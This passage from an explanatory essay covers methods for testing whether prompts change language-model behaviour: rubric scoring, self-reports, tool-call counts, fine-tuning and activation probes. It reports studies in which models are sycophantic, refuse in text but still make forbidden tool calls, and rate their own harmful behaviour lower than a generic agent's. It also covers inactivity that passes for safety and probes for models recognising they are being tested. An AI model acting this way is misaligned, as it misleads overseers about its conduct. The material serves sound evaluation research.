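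The near agreement between 6 and 5 is also weaker support than it looks, because the hidden rubric may list compassion too, and the judge applied it to answers that still contained the word. Scoring the paraphrased answers with the hidden rubric would test this. If the gain stays near 5, borrowed words weren't producing it. If it falls to 1, the hidden rubric was rewarding mostly the same words as the original rubric.

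The researchers could conclude from the table that the prompt modestly improved answers to requests like these, by a standard the prompt's writers had not seen. This would not establish that the model had become more compassionate in general, because it would produce the same figures by following the prompt on each request.

### What models report about themselves

Asking a model to describe its own conduct takes less work than testing it, but a prompt can easily change the description. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Han, Kocielnik and colleagues gave 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompts that described an agreeable or a self-controlled character. The models filled in personality questionnaires and did a task related to each trait.

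The agreeableness task measured sycophancy. The model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a conflicting opinion from the user, and the researchers recorded whether it switched. For self-control, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over in a game where most cards win points and a few lose them.

The researchers then tested how well each score revealed whether the model had received the character prompt. They used logistic regression, in which a coefficient β means that a score one standard deviation higher multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta}$. These are the ranges across three styles of prompt:

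| Character in the prompt | β for the matching self-report | β for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 3.6 to 4.4 | −0.05 to 0.32 (sycophancy) |
| Self-controlled | 2.2 to 2.9 | −0.14 to 0.20 (risk-taking) |

With a β of 3.95, a questionnaire score one standard deviation higher multiplies the odds that the model was given the agreeable prompt by about 52. With a β of 0.03, the figure for sycophancy with one style of prompt, the odds rise by only 3%. The prompts strongly changed the models' self-reports but had little effect on their behavior.

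The choice of tasks may explain part of this. Han and colleagues expected agreeable models to be sycophantic because the two traits go together in people, but a model told to be kind hasn't been told to abandon its view of a moral dilemma. Llama 3.3 70B conformed far more often when Bose's prompt mentioned group harmony and named the conformity experiment. A character prompt can change behavior if its wording is closely enough related to the behavior being scored.

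*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, September 2026) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. It used nine evaluations, on subjects such as sycophancy and lying under pressure, and 12 model configurations, including versions of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. Each model estimated how often it would show a given behaviour under various conditions, and the researchers compared these estimates with measured rates. The average correlation was 0.04, and it rose to 0.24 when the model saw the exact test questions.

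Even that 0.24 probably doesn't reflect self-knowledge, because asking the same questions about capable AI agents in general gave a correlation of 0.28, and averaging other models' predictions about themselves gave 0.35. Where a high rate would be harmful, the models also predicted a rate for themselves that was, on average, 15 percentage points lower than for a generic agent.

If a compassion prompt makes a model rate itself as kinder, the rating is poor evidence that the model behaves more kindly. Blandfort and Pawar didn't test intervention prompts, but they found that even without one, a model's self-descriptions barely reflect where it behaves well or badly.

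### Choices and tool calls

Researchers can avoid relying on a model's descriptions of itself by giving it a task, such as dividing a sum of money, choosing between options, or making tool calls (structured requests that cause other software to act, for example to open a record). A program can count these actions, as it can count moves in the prisoner's dilemma.

Models' statements are a poor guide to their actions. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models in simulated workplaces with access to confidential data. Every model sometimes refused a forbidden request in its text but made the forbidden tool call anyway. In *DelegationBench* (2026), models asked for permission much less often when they had to act than when they judged an action somebody else proposed. Models that more often judged it right to act without asking were not the ones that most often took the proposed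 action.

But a prompt can instruct an action as easily as a phrase. When Cartagena and Teixeira added a paragraph telling the models to check authorisation and leave sensitive data alone unless they had permission, the share of runs in which GPT-5.2 made no forbidden call rose from 31% to 73%, and the other five models improved too. Repeating the prompt's words can't explain these gains, but the result is still circular as evidence of a general disposition to protect privacy, because the paragraph names the action that the program counts.

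Measuring how much money a model gives has the same weakness. A model told to be compassionate will probably give more to a stranger because the instruction obviously suggests generosity. A better outcome to measure is an action that the prompt doesn't suggest. For the ibuprofen question, researchers could give the model a database of drug interactions and count how often it looks up warfarin before it answers. If a compassion prompt raised this rate, it would have changed more than the model's tone.

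Counting only harmful actions can also make inactivity look like good judgement. Without the added paragraph, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models, but it made no tool calls in 74% of its runs. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. A paragraph encouraging tool use raised DeepSeek V3.2's share of runs without forbidden calls from 21% to 50%, mainly because the model unexpectedly used its tools less. Researchers therefore also need to count completed legitimate tasks, just as XSTest complements SOSBench by counting refusals of harmless requests.

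The program that counts actions can be wrong too. *DelegationBench* used a strict rule that accepted a tool call only if every detail matched the proposed call, and 600 of 1,011 calls passed. Two reviewers checked a sample and estimated that about 95% carried out the intended action. Most mismatches were differences in formatting. If an intervention prompt changed how a model formats its calls, the strict rule would count this as a change in conduct.

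### Tasks with no room for the vocabulary

Some tasks call for output that has no room for the prompt's words. Suppose researchers ask a model to schedule a month of shifts for a hospital ward as a table of names and dates, and a program counts how many nurses work more than three nights in a row. If adding a compassion prompt lowers that number, the model can't have lowered it by repeating the word "compassion". It may still have read the prompt as an instruction to treat the nurses well, which would be a limited form of generalised change.

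The further a task is from the prompt, the smaller the effect is likely to be. The sample-size formula for comparing prompts gives about 63 answers per condition to detect an effect of d = 0.5 on letters to distressed people, and about 1,570 to detect an effect of d = 0.1 on the shifts. A study with 100 answers would probably miss the effect on the shifts, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the prompt had changed only the model's words. Using tasks at several distances from the prompt, like the passages in the reading trial, would help show whether the effect is real but narrow.

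Researchers can also include a measure that should get worse if the change is only verbal. For a prompt about acknowledging uncertainty, they can ask factual questions and have the model state how likely each answer is to be right. The Brier score is the average of

$$(\text{stated probability} - \text{outcome})^2$$

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Suppose the model always gets the easy half of the questions right and gets the hard half right 50% of the time:

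| How the model states its confidence | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on everything | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 60% on everything | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 95% on easy, 50% on hard | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Lowering confidence from 90% to 60% on every question leaves the overall score unchanged but makes the score on easy questions much worse. Genuine calibration, in the last row, improves the scores on both halves.

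However, a worse score doesn't prove that the change is only verbal. A model that really has become more cautious may also be too cautious on easy questions, and real consideration for a frightened person often takes more words. Researchers should decide before the study which losses would count against the prompt, because almost any loss is easy to explain afterwards.

### After the prompt is gone

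A new conversation without the intervention prompt starts from the baseline, so researchers testing whether the prompt's effect persists have to remove it partway through a conversation. The model might exchange ten messages with a user under the prompt and ten more after the researchers delete it. Its earlier answers are still in the input, though, and the model may keep copying their phrases. Paraphrasing those answers before the conversation continues would reduce the copying.

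The comparison also needs a baseline conversation of the same length, since long conversations that began with arithmetic made one model's answers safer in the contemplative follow-up. It can also show whether an effect fades while the prompt is still there. Han and colleagues cite earlier research finding that the effects of character prompts often weakened over long interactions. If a gain of 15 points in the first exchange shrinks to 4 by the thirtieth, the later figure matters more to a company whose customers chat for an hour. But fading doesn't show that the early gain was only a change in wording, because a model can also gradually stop following an instruction it followed at first.

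Training changes the model itself, so its effects can outlast any prompt. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, October 2026) compared training with prompting. The researchers wrote short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the point of view of someone who held one of six beliefs about themselves, for example that they were incapable or capable. They trained a separate copy of each of ten open models for each belief, using about 343 reactions per belief.

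The models then answered a questionnaire with 96 situations and six possible replies to each, one for each belief. The analysis covered only kinds of question absent from the training, such as how the person explains an event. The models chose the reply that matched their trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before. 44% to 88% of this shift remained when the models had a standard assistant prompt or no system prompt instead of the role used in training.

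The training also changed how models answered factual questions. Models trained to react as if they were incapable chose "I don't know" 7 to 16 points more often than models trained to react as if they were capable. The two versions scored about the same without that option, so they knew about as much. On questions that both could answer, the "incapable" version chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often. The phrase occurred in only 4 of its 343 training replies, so the model was probably not just repeating them. A rubric for humility might reward the "incapable" models for withholding answers they knew.

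Describing a belief in a prompt also shifted the questionnaire answers in every model, but this seems to be mostly because the replies echoed the description's wording. When Wu and colleagues controlled for how closely each reply resembled the description, the effect of the prompted belief fell from 0.28 to 0.02, while the trained belief still had an effect.

Prompts reproduced 14 of the 16 effects that training had on behaviour, in tasks such as choosing "I don't know". Both exceptions were in one model, Qwen3-8B. So even if a prompt raised a score mostly because the model repeated the prompt's words, it may also have changed behaviour that the score doesn't measure.

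These tasks were still quite close to a questionnaire, because the researchers measured the probability of fixed replies instead of letting the models write or act freely. To test whether the trained models favoured certain replies in any situation, they subtracted each reply's score after the neutral request "Say something". The shift in one Llama model then fell from about 22 points to 6 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. Training had a lasting effect, but this may have been as much a general preference for certain kinds of sentence as a belief the model applied to its situation.

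### Looking inside the model

Instead of scoring the words a model writes, researchers can examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a classifier built from these numbers. To build one for compassion, a researcher could record activations with and without a compassion prompt and find the direction in which they differ. However, the probe may detect only that the prompt is present, because the input text also differs between the two sets.

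*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, August 2026) showed how serious this problem can be. Noël wrote 36 pairs of prompts and used each pair to make a probe meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. One prompt in each pair announced a test and the other suggested ordinary use, but the tasks inside them were identical. Noël then measured how well the probes separated test questions from real requests in four sizes of the same model.

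The probe's score rose with model size under one pair of prompts (a correlation of 0.94) and fell under another (−0.82), although the pairs differed only in the prompt suggesting ordinary use. Correlations across four models are usually unreliable, but the pattern held when Noël split the test items in half. In two other model families, some pairs also gave positive correlations and others negative ones. In the main analysis, differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores.

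The test set had a similar flaw. A simple word-counting classifier with no access to the models' activations separated the set's two halves almost perfectly (0.993, where 0.5 is chance), so a high probe score might reflect the format of the questions. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison between models needs about nine pairs of prompts, even on a generous assumption about how much the models differ.

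Researchers can also steer a model, which means adding a direction to its activations, and measure what changes. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four small open models and measured both their self-reports on two questionnaires and their choices in two risk games. Directions built from descriptions of a risk-taking personality changed self-reports in 31 of 40 tests and choices in none of 40. Directions built from the model's own choices in a game changed its choices in all 16 tests but hardly affected its self-reports.

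Directions built from instructions such as "take maximum risks" seemed to change both. But those instructions also told the model to turn over as many cards as possible, so the directions might have represented large numbers as well as risk. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed the parts associated with quantities and other surface features, only 32% of the directions' effect on choices remained, compared with 74% for directions built from the model's own choices.

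Some of what they removed may have been genuine, since taking more risk in the card game means turning over more cards. A compassion probe needs similar checks. Researchers could build it from examples of considerate conduct that avoid the prompt's vocabulary, then test whether it still responds to a library notice that merely mentions compassion.
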